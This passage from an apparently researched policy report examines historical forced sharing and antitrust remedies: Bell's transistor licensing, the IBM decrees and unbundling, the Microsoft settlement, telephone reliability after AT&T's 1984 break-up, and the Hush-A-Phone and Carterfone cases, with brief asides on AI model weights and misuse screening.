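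Production stayed small and unreliable for years. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) reports that only Western Electric seriously tried to make the original point-contact transistor in quantity. Texas Instruments could not make its early junction transistors uniform, so it tested each one and marked its grade with coloured paint. Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* estimates that the whole industry made only about a million germanium transistors in the first five years.

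### Who received it abroad

The NATO rule that Burgess describes either had exceptions or did not last. A list of 34 companies at the 1952 symposium, reproduced in EEJournal, includes Philips of the Netherlands and several British firms, but also Siemens, Telefunken and Felten & Guilleaume from West Germany, which did not join NATO until 1955, and Ericsson from Sweden, which did not join until 2024. At least nine of the listed companies are European, which leaves up to five of the 14 foreign licensees unidentified.

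No Japanese company is on the list of participants, and the Computer History Museum is almost certainly wrong to count Sony among them. Masaru Ibuka, one of Sony's founders, visited the United States in March 1952 and could not get a meeting with Bell or Western Electric, according to the last part of EEJournal's series. An acquaintance in New York kept asking on the company's behalf until Western Electric agreed to a provisional licence in 1953. Japan's trade ministry had already refused Ibuka permission because it thought transistors too complex for a small firm, and it now refused again. It relented only after a change of personnel at the end of the year.

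In 1954 Ibuka and his colleague Kazuo Iwama went to the United States to learn the process from Western Electric. Iwama sent reports home, and Sony's engineers had a working point-contact transistor a week before he returned. Hackaday's *How Sony Mastered The Transistor* (2024), which summarises a video history, reports that Western Electric was unwilling to share its crystal-growing technology with Sony. Texas Instruments, which had bought the same licence, got to see the crystal puller. Sony tried to make a different type of transistor in 1954 but failed.

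Japan also had sources of transistor knowledge other than Bell. *Discrete Semiconductor Devices, etc*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, records that Japan's Electrical Communications Laboratories had made a point-contact transistor amplify a signal by November 1950. At that point Bell was not yet offering licences to anyone. Kobe Kogyo started production in January 1954 using a General Electric method, and Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi worked under a contract with RCA. By July 1956 all four companies and Sony also had Bell licences, according to *Japanese Transistor History* (2017), a hobbyist's account. Even if Bell had refused every Japanese applicant, the knowledge would have reached Japan through Bell's American rivals.

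The histories of the programme mention no applicants from the Soviet bloc and no rule about such applicants. A NATO-only policy would have excluded them, but there were Swedish and German licensees, so it is unclear what the policy was. A US patent has no force outside the United States, so a Soviet factory supplying its own country did not need that licence. It lacked know-how, but by 1958 anyone could buy much of that in book form. Even the transistor's adoption in Japan is thinly researched. In 2024 Glickman, in *Quick historical inquiry*, asked other historians on a colleague's behalf for reliable work on how US antitrust policy affected it. Respondents suggested three articles, two of them about Sony.

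The 1956 decree gave foreign companies access to Bell's patents but limited access to its manufacturing drawings to American companies. Western Electric had therefore taught Sony more in 1954 than the decree later required it to teach any foreign company.

### What kind of evidence this is about proliferation

The case partly supports both sides of the argument about forced sharing. Opponents can note that within about two years of the symposium, companies with no background in semiconductors were making a military technology on two continents. Supporters can reply that scientists in Japan had reproduced the device without Bell's help, and that the spread also served American defence. History of Computer Communications reports that the armed forces bought most of the roughly 90,000 point-contact transistors made by 1952. By 1962, almost all new American bombing and fire-control systems used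 transistors. The histories do not show whether Soviet forces also got transistors sooner because of the licences.

The difficulty of making transistors acted as a safeguard. A recipient of the technology who wanted to produce them in quantity had to learn to grow crystals, which took training, equipment and often someone who had done it before. An asset that works as soon as it is copied, such as the weights of an AI model, would not have this safeguard.

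Bell also taught its licensees willingly, because it expected to profit from their improvements, wanted to look generous while the lawsuit was pending, and could decide whom to admit and what to show them. A company that shares under a court order has less reason to explain anything well. The know-how provisions of the 1956 decree, which Western Electric reprinted, were accordingly much narrower than the symposium. They did not require Bell to train anyone or show them a factory, and stated that Bell gave no "warranty of success" to those who used them.

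## IBM and Microsoft under antitrust pressure: the company histories

The day after a court approved the Bell decree in January 1956, a federal judge in New York approved one for IBM. Unlike the Bell decree, it required the company to train outsiders. IBM led the market for tabulating machines, which sorted and totalled data punched into cards, and was moving into electronic computers. It remained under the decree for the next forty years, and for thirteen of them it also faced a lawsuit that sought to break it up, though no court ever did so. IBM's history is the main evidence for the idea that the threat of a remedy can change a firm's behaviour.

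### The 1956 decree, clause by clause

The government had sued in January 1952. As the U.S. Department of Justice recalled in a later court filing, one of its complaints was that IBM leased its tabulating machines and refused to sell them. If nobody outside IBM owned a machine, nobody could resell one, and independent repairers had little to work on. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), Judge David Edelstein approved these terms:

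| Subject | What IBM had to do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale | Offer its machines for sale as well as lease, at prices reasonably related to the rent | It had to sell a custom machine only to the customer concerned |
| Repair | Sell parts to owners and outside repairers, and train the repairers much as it trained its own engineers | The training duty lasted five years and excluded employees of rival manufacturers |
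| Patents | License its existing patents on cards, tabulating machines and computers, and those of the next five years, to any applicant | IBM could charge a reasonable royalty, except on existing card patents, and could usually ask for access to the applicant's patents |
| Technical information | Give licensees drawings and production methods | Punched-card equipment only, for manufacture in the United States, for five years |
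| Service bureau | Move its business of processing other firms' data into a separate company, and supply that company on the same terms as its competitors | IBM could own the new company outright |
| Cards | After seven years, sell any card-making capacity above half the national total | IBM could avoid this by showing that there was real competition |

IBM also had to let customers modify its machines and attach other makers' equipment to them. Applicants for licenses to IBM's patents could start using the patents at once, while the royalty was still under negotiation.

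The IBM decree gave licensees more help with know-how than Bell's did in one way. IBM had to explain its drawings further if a licensee reported that they were inadequate, whereas Bell gave no warranty that its drawings would work. But a company that wanted to build computers, the technology that was about to matter most, could get only IBM's patents and not its manufacturing know-how.

The IBM decree has no equivalent of the Bell decree's national-security exception for drawings. Its closest provisions are two maintenance exceptions. IBM could refuse to service a machine if a customer had altered it too much for IBM's ordinary repair staff to work on, and its leases could forbid changes that would make a machine much more expensive to maintain. Another clause barred IBM from requiring customers to say what they would use a standard machine for. A similar clause today would be a serious problem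 for a frontier AI developer that screens its users for misuse.

Wiener, writing in the trade press in 1996, credits the decree with creating independent businesses that leased and traded IBM equipment. The court lifted the service-bureau rules only in January 1996, according to the Federal Register (1996), and its order in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1997) phased out the rest of the decree.

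### The 1969 suit

By the late 1960s, IBM's System/360 was the world's most successful line of mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used. Its rival Control Data sued it in 1968, and the Justice Department sued in January 1969. In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), the law professor Tim Wu describes the government's case. The government sought to break up IBM, which it estimated took about 70% of revenue from general-purpose computers. It accused IBM of tying software to hardware at a single price, of selling "fighting machines" meant to scare off competitors rather than make a profit, and of announcing products it had reason to think it couldn't deliver on time.

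The trial opened in 1975, again before Edelstein, and lasted six years. The government's case filled 104,000 pages of transcript, and IBM called 856 witnesses. Robert Bork, a leading critic of antitrust enforcement, called the case "Antitrust's Vietnam". The government had hoped to use a large database of alleged misconduct that Control Data had built, but Control Data settled in 1973 and gave the files to IBM, which destroyed them. On 8 January 1982, the day of the Bell settlement, the Justice Department dropped the case as without merit, and IBM accepted no new decree.

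### Why IBM began to charge for software

Before 1969, IBM didn't charge its customers separately for software and programming help. Independent software companies already existed, but IBM's free programs undercut them, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. On 23 June 1969, IBM put separate prices on 17 programs, a change known as unbundling. It cut its hardware prices by only 3%, which caused an outcry.

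Wu argues that antitrust pressure caused IBM to unbundle, and the documents mostly support him. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote in his memoirs that the company's general counsel considered bundling a glaring violation of the law and expected IBM to lose if it had to defend the practice. Watson decided to unbundle in late 1968. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, Humphrey, who ran IBM's programming, remembered similar warnings from the lawyers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams, a member of the task force that planned the change, recalled that "it was primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit" and that IBM would have waited another five years if it could.

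The main rival explanation, from a 1983 history by the economists Fisher, McKie and Mancke, is that IBM mostly wanted to cut the cost of supporting customers. Fisher had been IBM's chief economic witness. During the case, IBM had good reason to prefer a business explanation, because admitting a legal motive would have helped the government. Watson and Williams gave their accounts after the case ended, when the admission could no longer hurt IBM's defense. Rising support costs may have made the decision easier, but the legal motive is well documented.

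It is harder to show that the software industry needed the legal pressure. *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020), a post on Truth on the Market, a blog generally sceptical of antitrust enforcement, argues that unbundling would probably have happened anyway. IBM already charged separately for programming on government contracts because it had to compete for them. Williams called the change "inevitable", though he may have meant legally inevitable. IBM also faced private lawsuits. Martin Goetz, whose company sold software for IBM machines, recalled in a discussion published by the Computer History Museum (2013) that the company sued in April 1969 to protect the products it was planning. Williams's estimate of five years is probably the best available guess at how much time the legal pressure saved.

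The threat of a suit was enough to persuade Watson to unbundle. He made the decision before the government filed. Wu adds that the pending case then kept IBM from bundling again. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that lawyers blocked a plan to do so.

The results varied by type of software. Independent companies did well in databases, where IBM now charged for its own product. IBM also charged for CICS, which handled online transactions, but CICS kept nearly all of its market, and Grad couldn't explain why. IBM didn't charge for its operating systems until the late 1970s, and even after that no major competitor challenged them on its mainframes. Sales of packaged software also grew slowly at first. By Wu's figures, American sales were still only $5.9 billion in 1987.

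### Compatible machines and the 1984 undertaking

The free operating systems helped a different group of rivals, the makers of IBM-compatible hardware. IBM licensed only the software it charged for, so its operating systems were in the public domain. In 1975 Gene Amdahl, who had led the design of the System/360, began selling mainframes that ran them. Other companies already made disk drives that plugged into IBM's computers. Customers could switch to these products without rewriting their programs. But the manufacturers had to know exactly how IBM's products connected to each other, and IBM could change that with each new model.

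The European Commission took up this complaint in December 1980. It accused IBM of holding back interface information for the System/370, which had replaced the 360, and of including memory and basic software in the price of the processor. IBM settled in August 1984 with an undertaking, without admitting a violation. It agreed to sell the processors in Europe without memory, or with only enough for testing. It also agreed to disclose hardware interfaces within four months of announcing a product, or when the product started shipping if that came sooner. It would disclose software interfaces by general release.

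The undertaking was an interoperability duty and required less disclosure than the technical-information clause of 1956. Competitors learned how to connect to an IBM machine but not how to build one. IBM ended the undertaking in 1995. Until then, it still had to answer to an antitrust authority, even though the American case was over.

### The IBM PC

IBM built its first personal computer in twelve months, largely from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. IBM didn't buy the operating system or ask for an exclusive licence, so Microsoft could also sell it to companies such as Compaq, whose compatible machines eroded IBM's lead.

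Wu thinks fear of antitrust law helps to explain this. He accepts that IBM bought parts from other companies mainly to save time. Bill Lowe, the first head of the PC team, said IBM's usual methods would have taken four years and 300 people. But an exclusive licence would have been just as quick. Wu relies here on Joseph Porac, who studied the deal and gave two reasons: IBM had had bad experiences managing such code itself, and it suffered from "antitrust phobia". IBM also turned down a chance to buy 10% of Microsoft in 1986, and Lowe later said it hadn't wanted to seem too dominant in PCs.

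This part of the argument is weaker than the part about unbundling. Wu himself reports that IBM offered to buy a competing operating system, CP/M, outright, which a company afraid to own one would be unlikely to do. IBM also expected its copyright in the BIOS, the built-in code that starts the machine, to block copies of the PC, so it may have thought it didn't need an exclusive deal. Compaq and others later got around the copyright by writing their own versions. In December 1982, IBM agreed to pay $250 million for about 12% of Intel, so it was willing to buy into at least one important supplier. Wu could reply that it did so only after the American case had ended.

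Wu also argues, quoting Grad, that unbundling gave PC software companies their business model. In the 1985 interview, Grad called any influence on how the PC evolved at IBM remote and indirect. Both statements can be true, because software companies could have copied separate pricing regardless of what IBM's PC team was thinking. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson explain IBM's later trouble with PCs as a conflict between its old and new businesses, without relying on antitrust.

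### The cost of restraint

Most people who have studied IBM agree that the case made it cautious. The journalist Paul Carroll, whom Wu quotes, reported that lawyers decided what employees could say in meetings and that developers could not buy a competitor's machine to examine it. According to the blog post *IBM and the Structure of the IT Industry*, Louis Gerstner, a later chief executive, wrote that years of such scrutiny must change behaviour. He joined IBM in 1993, so he inferred this rather than witnessing it.

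Commentators disagree about whether IBM's caution did any good. According to Truth on the Market, IBM's market share fell from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982, and it cut prices to win business back only after the suit ended. If the suit was the reason, it made room for rivals while customers paid more. Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that antitrust gets too much credit and competition too little, and that scrutiny has often slowed innovation. In 2011, the economists Crandall and Jackson doubted that the case contributed much to the industry's changes. Wu replies that they never mention IBM's unbundling. Showalter (2025), a lawyer in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also attributes the unbundling to enforcement pressure.

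Wu concludes that governments should seek break-ups if they want firms to change, because only a serious threat works. IBM's unbundling decision is good evidence for this, but it does little to justify a thirteen-year case, because the clearest benefit came before the case began.

### The companies around Microsoft

The Microsoft case allows a rough comparison group, which one company's history alone can't provide. The American government accused Microsoft of using its monopoly in operating systems to block competitors. The 2001 settlement didn't break up the company but made it open up its interfaces, with an exception for security. Thatchenkery and Katila (2022), in *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, followed 78 listed American companies from 1998 to 2004. These companies made infrastructure software, which runs a business's databases,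 networks and other internal systems.

Microsoft had about 15% of the market in two of the five product areas, databases and developer tools, and less than 2% in each of the other three. Thatchenkery and Katila expected the settlement to matter most where Microsoft was strong, so they used difference-in-differences to compare companies in those two areas with companies in the other three. They matched the companies on characteristics such as size, location and research spending, which left a sample of 66 companies.

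After the settlement, companies in Microsoft's strong areas applied for 4.2 more patents a year relative to companies in other areas, a large rise against an average of between five and six. The rise came from companies with less than 10% of their market, and it persisted when the study was extended to 2011.

Return on sales (profit as a share of revenue), however, fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The size of the fall is uncertain because the reported coefficient, −0.58, would normally mean 58 points. With ten years of data after the settlement, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The companies launched no more products than before. They also had fewer competitors, as the number of private companies fell by about 30% in Microsoft's strong areas and 20% elsewhere.

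Thatchenkery and Katila think smaller companies had relied on Microsoft's help more than they realised. For example, Microsoft had offered a fast, well-supported version of the Java programming system, but phased it out after the government accused the company of trying to undermine other versions. The study covers only five product areas, however, so anything else that affected databases or developer tools after 2001 could distort the result. Free open-source databases were spreading in those years and could have reduced profits.

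The strongest evidence that the settlement mattered is in the companies' annual reports. The share naming Microsoft as a competitor fell from 91% to 66% in areas where Microsoft was strong, but only from 66% to 60% in the others. Microsoft's sales also grew more slowly in its strong areas, but this is weaker evidence because its sales in the other areas started from a tiny base, which makes fast growth easier.

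Lower profits could have left small suppliers with less money for testing, but the study did not measure faults or break-ins. It cannot show an effect on security inventions either, because security software was in the comparison group, as cryptography was in the study of the Bell break-up.

### What the histories record about security

Wu's chapter and the interviews with IBM's staff deal with prices, products and lawyers, and contain almost nothing about break-ins or failures. Grad did recall that when software was free, IBM wanted an impressive catalogue of programs for its smaller machines and hardly worried about whether each one worked. Once IBM had to make a profit on every program, it presumably had more reason to fix them, but nobody in the interview gives failure rates.

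IBM worked on security in these years. In 1976 it introduced RACF, which controls who can use which files on a mainframe, and in 1978 a small independent company released a competing product, ACF2. Unbundling probably helped that competitor, because customers had become used to buying software from companies other than IBM. Determining whether mainframes became harder to break into as a result would require counts of security incidents before and after, both at IBM and at similar companies that faced no lawsuit.

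A company history can't provide that comparison, and a lawsuit may distort the records that historians use. IBM's lawyers controlled what staff could discuss, and the company destroyed files that might have been used against it. A firm that fears a break-up may also discourage its engineers from writing frankly about weaknesses in its products, even though its staff would need such documents to learn from a failure.

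## Telephone reliability and defence communications after the 1984 break-up

The telephone industry has failure records of a kind that IBM's history lacks. The Defense Department wrote down what it expected to go wrong before the break-up, and regulators and auditors counted service interruptions afterwards. The department had a lot at stake because it leased from AT&T many of the circuits that would carry orders to bomber and missile crews in a nuclear war.

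### The case for a single manager

*AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) gives the fullest account of the department's position. Bolling, an Army colonel who had commanded a signal battalion, worried mainly about who would be in charge of the network. Before the break-up, AT&T could trace a fault anywhere between two telephones, reroute the call and send a repair crew. Afterwards, three companies might each run part of the same circuit, and none would be responsible for the whole.

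In February 1981 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Attorney General that control of the country's strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network. In April his deputy asked the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against the company. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, told the press he intended "to litigate it to the eyeballs".

The Defense Department gave its reasons in a study dated 30 June 1981. Its main argument was that AT&T planned the network as a whole because it owned most of it, while independent companies would have less reason to plan together. The department did not believe that any contract could make up for this. It expected serious harm at first and a "lethal" effect in the long run, as joint planning died out.

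Judge Greene had reason to be wary of such documents. In 1953, during the first Bell suit, the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. According to Greene, AT&T wrote its answer as if it were a letter from the department, and the Secretary of Defense sent it to the Attorney General the following week with two minor changes.

AT&T submitted the 1981 study in court as evidence in its defence. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) examined how the department had prepared the study and found that AT&T had not written it but had supplied nearly all of its technical content, which nobody in the department had properly checked. AT&T was also the only company that saw the draft and could suggest changes. Greene admitted the study but gave it less weight. He reasoned that the department had held these views since at least 1956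 and would have expressed them without AT&T's help.

The episode is a good reason to discount the study's technical claims, but it also supports the worry behind them, because dividing AT&T was risky if only AT&T knew how the network worked. A Defense Department lawyer testified that no federal agency had understood the network until AT&T explained it for the study.

Some figures from before the break-up also supported the case for a single manager. Paulson's master's thesis, *The Impact of the AT&T Divestiture on the Strategic Air Command* (1984), cites a government analysis of high-priority circuits between February and June 1981. Outages affected 8.3% of the circuits that Bell provided from end to end, but about 31% of those it provided jointly with other carriers. The all-Bell circuits were available 96.6% of the time and the joint ones 87.2%.

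These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Joint circuits may have served more remote bases, which would make them less reliable regardless of who ran them. The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Taken literally, they imply that circuits with an outage were out of service for an average of two months out of the five. That is implausible for high-priority military lines, so at least one of the figures probably measures something else.

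### Slower orders, working circuits

After the Bell companies separated on 1 January 1984, the military's wait for new long-distance service rose from 30 days to 160, according to *Learning to Live With Divestiture* (Rudigier, 1985), an essay written at the Army War College. Rudigier blames the new division of responsibilities and says that neither the Defense Department nor the companies had enough staff or suitable procedures for orders involving several suppliers. The companies were reducing the backlog by the time he wrote, but he still considered it serious.

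The break-up was probably not the only cause of the delay. A year earlier, new FCC rules had stopped AT&T's long-distance arm from supplying telephones and terminals along with its lines, so customers had to order the two separately. Paulson describes two circuits that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, ordered for a 1984 exercise but never received. The command partly blamed AT&T's own equipment subsidiary, which had ordered the lines too late.

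Circuits that were already in place did better. The command's staff told Paulson that their leased systems had not become significantly less reliable, and that some had improved. The evidence is thin because Paulson was writing within months of the break-up and the command kept no long-term record of outages. It kept repair tickets for only 90 days, and AT&T's monthly reports covered only AT&T's part of each system. Still, apart from the delays, there is no sign of the serious short-term damage the department had predicted.

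### Replacing the single manager

The government set up several new bodies to take over AT&T's coordinating role. President Reagan created the first, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, in September 1982, a few weeks after Greene approved the settlement. (Paulson gives this date correctly, while Rudigier credits the committee to a 1984 order.) Its members were the heads of 30 companies and industry bodies, including AT&T and its rivals GTE and MCI. Their main early achievement was a plan for companies to restore service together in an emergency. The plan led to the National Coordinating Center, which opened on 3 January 1984, two days after the break-up.

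Executive Order 12472, which Reagan signed that April, provided the legal framework. Since 1963 a small federal office, the National Communications System, had tried to coordinate government agencies' networks. Its only authority was a presidential memorandum, and until 1981 it had little money or staff. The order gave the office formal standing, made the Secretary of Defense responsible for it and defined the roles of the other agencies. The order also required the office to run the joint centre and make sure the country's communications could survive any emergency.

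Twelve companies and industry groups sent representatives to the centre, where terminals connected them to their organisations' operations rooms. The centre left routine orders and repairs to the agencies and companies, and stepped in when an agency could not get the service it needed. Rudigier reports that it helped in more than forty cases in its first year, but does not say how they turned out. Its members also wrote restoration plans for particular disasters, such as a California earthquake, and held exercises to test them. The centre relied on the companies' cooperation in peacetime, but in a war the President's emergency powers would allow government officials there to direct the companies' representatives.

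The local companies also had to set up the single point of contact that the 1982 decree required. The Defense Department had complained that the proposed decree gave this body no resources, no clear funding and no clear authority over the companies, and Greene agreed that the concerns were legitimate. AT&T's reorganisation plan then provided for a joint group to prepare the local companies' emergency plans and coordinate their response in a crisis.

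The government went back to a single manager for its most critical systems. The FCC waived its equipment rules for 21 networks, including those that would alert the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Strategic Air Command, so that AT&T could again supply both lines and equipment.

This made it easier for AT&T to avoid competition. For example, when one command upgraded its network, AT&T compared switches from 19 suppliers and chose its own subsidiary's model in less than a week, mainly because that model was sure to work with the switch already at headquarters. GTE, which served some of the bases, objected that the military was using the waiver to justify a purchase without competing bids. A few months later AT&T admitted it could not supply enough of the switches. By then the command was also considering replacing the headquarters switch, which would have removed the main reason for rejecting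 the other suppliers.

### Counting the failures

The FCC set up a programme to detect any decline in local telephone service after the break-up. Kraushaar (1991), in *Update on Quality of Service for the Bell Operating Companies*, reports that most measures held steady or improved between 1985 and 1990. The measures covered customer satisfaction, the wait for a dial tone, sound quality, on-time installation and blocked calls. The main exception was a small fall in on-time installations for households, from 98.0% to 97.6%.

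These figures are some evidence against a gradual decline. But the companies collected the data themselves, often by their own standards, and the series starts in 1985, so it would miss a drop in the first year after the break-up. It also leaves out rare, catastrophic failures. Kraushaar warned that electronic switches had improved everyday service but made breakdowns more likely to be severe. The FCC released his report on 31 July 1991, about a month after two such breakdowns.

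The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made the first national count of large telephone outages. For *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), GAO asked 18 companies to list every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. The companies reported 1,006 outages affecting 69.3 million customers in total. That total presumably counts a customer once for each outage.

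| Cause | Outages | Customers affected (millions) | Average length (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 198 | 37.0 | 2.2 |
| Telephone company errors | 148 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Hardware | 273 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Cable cuts | 157 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Natural disasters and similar events | 45 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Suppliers' errors | 52 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Other or several causes | 133 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Software caused a fifth of the outages, but those outages affected more than half of the customers. The ten largest failures affected 37.5 million customers, and eight of them happened in 1991.

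The first very large failure came on 15 January 1990, when a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance network across the country for nine hours. This is almost certainly the outage that GAO lists as affecting 21.7 million customers. In June 1991, two failures cut off local service to 8 million people in areas served by Bell Atlantic and Pacific Bell. Similar failures hit Pittsburgh and San Francisco in early July. In September, AT&T lost most of its long-distance service to and from New York City for more than seven hours. Air traffic controllers lost radar, radio and computer links, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

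### How a software fault spread

Older telephone networks sent the instructions for setting up a call over the same circuit as the conversation. In the 1980s companies moved those instructions to a separate data network, using a standard called Signalling System 7. Calls connected faster and companies could reroute traffic more easily, but a fault in one switch could now reach the control computers of others. In January 1990 it spread like this:

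1. A switch in New York detected a minor fault, told its neighbours to stop sending it calls and restarted itself, which took a few seconds.
2. When it came back, it began sending out calls again. Each neighbouring switch took the first message as a sign that the New York switch was working and started updating its own records.
3. Sometimes a second message arrived about a hundredth of a second later, before the neighbour had finished. An error in recently installed software then made the neighbour damage its own data.
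4. The neighbour detected the damage and restarted as well.
5. As it recovered, it sent messages to other switches and triggered the same error in them.

Restarting a switch normally cleared a fault, but this time the restarts spread it, and the switches kept disabling each other until AT&T's engineers reduced the number of messages on the signalling network. Spare switches and alternative routes did not help, because all of AT&T's long-distance switches ran the same program.

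### Break-up, competition or technology?

The January 1990 failure was very different from the kind the Defense Department had predicted. It started and spread inside AT&T's network, in switches and software that AT&T had designed, so it didn't involve any boundary between companies. Other long-distance networks kept working, so AT&T's customers could still place long-distance calls if they knew a rival's dialling code, an option that hardly existed under the old monopoly.

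The failures of June and July 1991 are more closely connected to the break-up. Once the local companies were independent, they could buy equipment from new suppliers. Bell Atlantic and Pacific Bell both bought signalling computers from DSC Communications, a Texas manufacturer that later sent them a faulty software update. Because they ran the same code, the two companies were exposed to the same fault despite their separate ownership. Perhaps the old Bell System would have tested the update more thoroughly, but it would also have relied on a single supplier, Western Electric, whose mistakes could have affected far more of the country.

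The September 1991 failure began when an AT&T building in New York lost power. Staff missed the alarms while the backup batteries ran down, so neither the break-up nor new software explains the failure.

Noam (1991), in *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*, blamed competition for part of the problem. An economist and former telephone regulator in New York, he told Congress that rival companies were introducing new services and software faster, with less time for testing. This is plausible, but he gave no figures for testing times before and after the break-up. He also pointed out that Japan and Sweden, which had not broken up their main telephone companies, had suffered failures in the same signalling system.

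The case for technology as the main cause is stronger. In 1980, 26% of the large local companies' switching offices used computers to connect calls, and GAO expected the figure to reach 94% by 1994. Two optical fibres could carry 80,000 calls at once, so an accidental cut during digging could disconnect far more people than before. These changes would have made individual failures larger no matter who owned the network.

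Nobody has the figures to properly compare large outages before and after 1984. The FCC knew little about outages before 1990, and GAO's survey goes back no further. Older records show that the monopoly had problems too. In the late 1960s, customers in some places waited so long for a dial tone that the FCC opened an investigation. The break-up may have made large failures somewhat more likely, but the evidence is weak, and new technology explains most of the change.

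### Spare capacity

The old system of regulation allowed Bell a return on its investment, so the company could profit from building more than it needed, a practice regulators call goldplating. Rudigier writes that AT&T had overdesigned many of its facilities, which left room for growth and gave key centres some protection against attack. He expected AT&T to stop overdesigning as it lost business to cheaper carriers.

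Noam agreed that companies now had less reason to build spare capacity, but he thought a change in regulation was partly responsible. Regulators were replacing the old system with price caps, which let a company keep any money it saves, including on maintenance. Regulators can cap a monopoly's prices too, so this pressure to cut costs does not depend on a break-up. It also seems manageable, since service in New York got worse under a rate freeze but recovered when regulators paid closer attention.

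His other two arguments apply more directly to a divided industry. A call that crosses several networks is only as good as the worst of them, so a company gains little by keeping its own network better than the others. Customers also cannot check how reliable a network is before they buy, which encourages companies to compete on price instead.

On the other hand, competition gave the country more networks. Rudigier counted about 400 companies selling long-distance service in 1984, using a mix of satellite, fibre, cable and radio links. A customer who paid for two networks could use one as a backup for the other, if the two were compatible and did not share a cable or building.

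The Federal Aviation Administration had not bought enough backup communications for air traffic control when AT&T's New York service failed. Noam told Congress that public agencies such as the FAA tended to go without backup and then complain when service failed. The agency later told GAO that it was buying a new communications network to prevent a repeat.

Nobody measured the country's spare capacity before and after 1984, so it is hard to say whether the total rose or fell, but responsibility for arranging it clearly shifted. AT&T had built it into the network and charged everyone for it, whereas after the break-up customers who needed extra protection increasingly had to ask for it themselves. Rudigier concluded that if the government wanted competition, it would have to pay for protected facilities and alternative routes where defence required them.

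### Reporting and learning from outages

The failures of 1990 and 1991 led the FCC to take a much larger role in reliability. In December 1991 it set up the Network Reliability Council, whose members included the heads of most major telephone companies. From April 1992 it required telephone companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. Companies had 90 minutes to notify the FCC and 30 days to send a full report.

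On the council's advice, the FCC later lowered the reporting threshold to 30,000 customers and also required reports on outages that affected emergency calls, airports, nuclear power plants or major military sites. Some of these reports contained sensitive information, so in 1993 the National Communications System took over those about nuclear plants and military sites. From 1994, companies also had to identify the root cause of each outage and consider whether the council's recommended practices could have prevented it or reduced its effects.

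The council also arranged for an industry committee to circulate the reports quickly, so that other companies could check their networks for the same fault. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), which worked for the council, thought this was probably the committee's most useful service. When the team surveyed the industry in 1995, only the local and long-distance telephone companies were sharing outage information across the industry. Mobile companies generally kept it within their own corporate groups. The companies that shared were the ones the FCC required to report, which suggests that the rule helped, although some had exchanged information for years before the rule took effect.

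The count of large outages rose at first. Using the 50,000-customer threshold, GAO recorded 24 between April and September 1990, 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in those of 1992. Some of the 1992 increase may reflect better reporting, because companies had to report outages as they happened that year but gave the earlier figures afterwards in a questionnaire.

Ordinary local service remained very reliable. Kraushaar, in *Quality-of-Service Measurement and the Federal Communications Commission*, examined the FCC's new data for 1991 and 1992. In a typical quarter, 10% to 15% of local switches had an outage, but most of these lasted less than two minutes. Longer switch outages put the average line out of service for up to a minute and a half per quarter, so by this measure a line worked at least 99.998% of the time. He saw no obvious decline since 1985 in the two older measures that the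 FCC still collected, customer satisfaction and the wait for a dial tone.

More signs of strain had appeared by 1995. Kraushaar (1996), in *Update on Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies*, found that overall quality had generally stayed high but that complaints had risen at certain companies, along with problems in installation and repair. He linked these problems partly to unexpected growth in demand and partly to staff cuts and consolidation. The local companies still had few competitors for ordinary calls, so price caps probably explain those cuts better than competition does.

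## Safety when a dominant firm must connect or carry everyone

Decades before its 1984 break-up, Bell argued that telephone attachments made by outsiders would damage its network. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. Every duty to connect or serve others raises the same problem, because the firm that best understands the dangers often has the most to gain from exaggerating them.

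### The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use between 1921 and December 1948, when its maker complained to the FCC that the telephone companies were telling customers and dealers the device violated the tariff. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later. It found that the cup did no physical damage and called the companies' only claim of a physical effect, that phones would be left off the hook more often, "largely conjectural". But it concluded that the cup harmed the telephone system because a user who sealed it against his face sounded quieter and less distinct.

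The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). Only the two people on the call heard any difference, and a caller could muffle his voice just as well by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". It also thought it inherently unfair that Bell could sell its own attachments until the FCC told it to stop, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission to start.

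AT&T rewrote its tariff in 1957 but kept a ban on devices that linked the telephone network to other communications systems. These included the Carterfone, which passed sound between a telephone caller and someone on a mobile radio when a radio operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in its cradle. It had no electrical connection to the telephone line. Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. When AT&T moved against his customers, he brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

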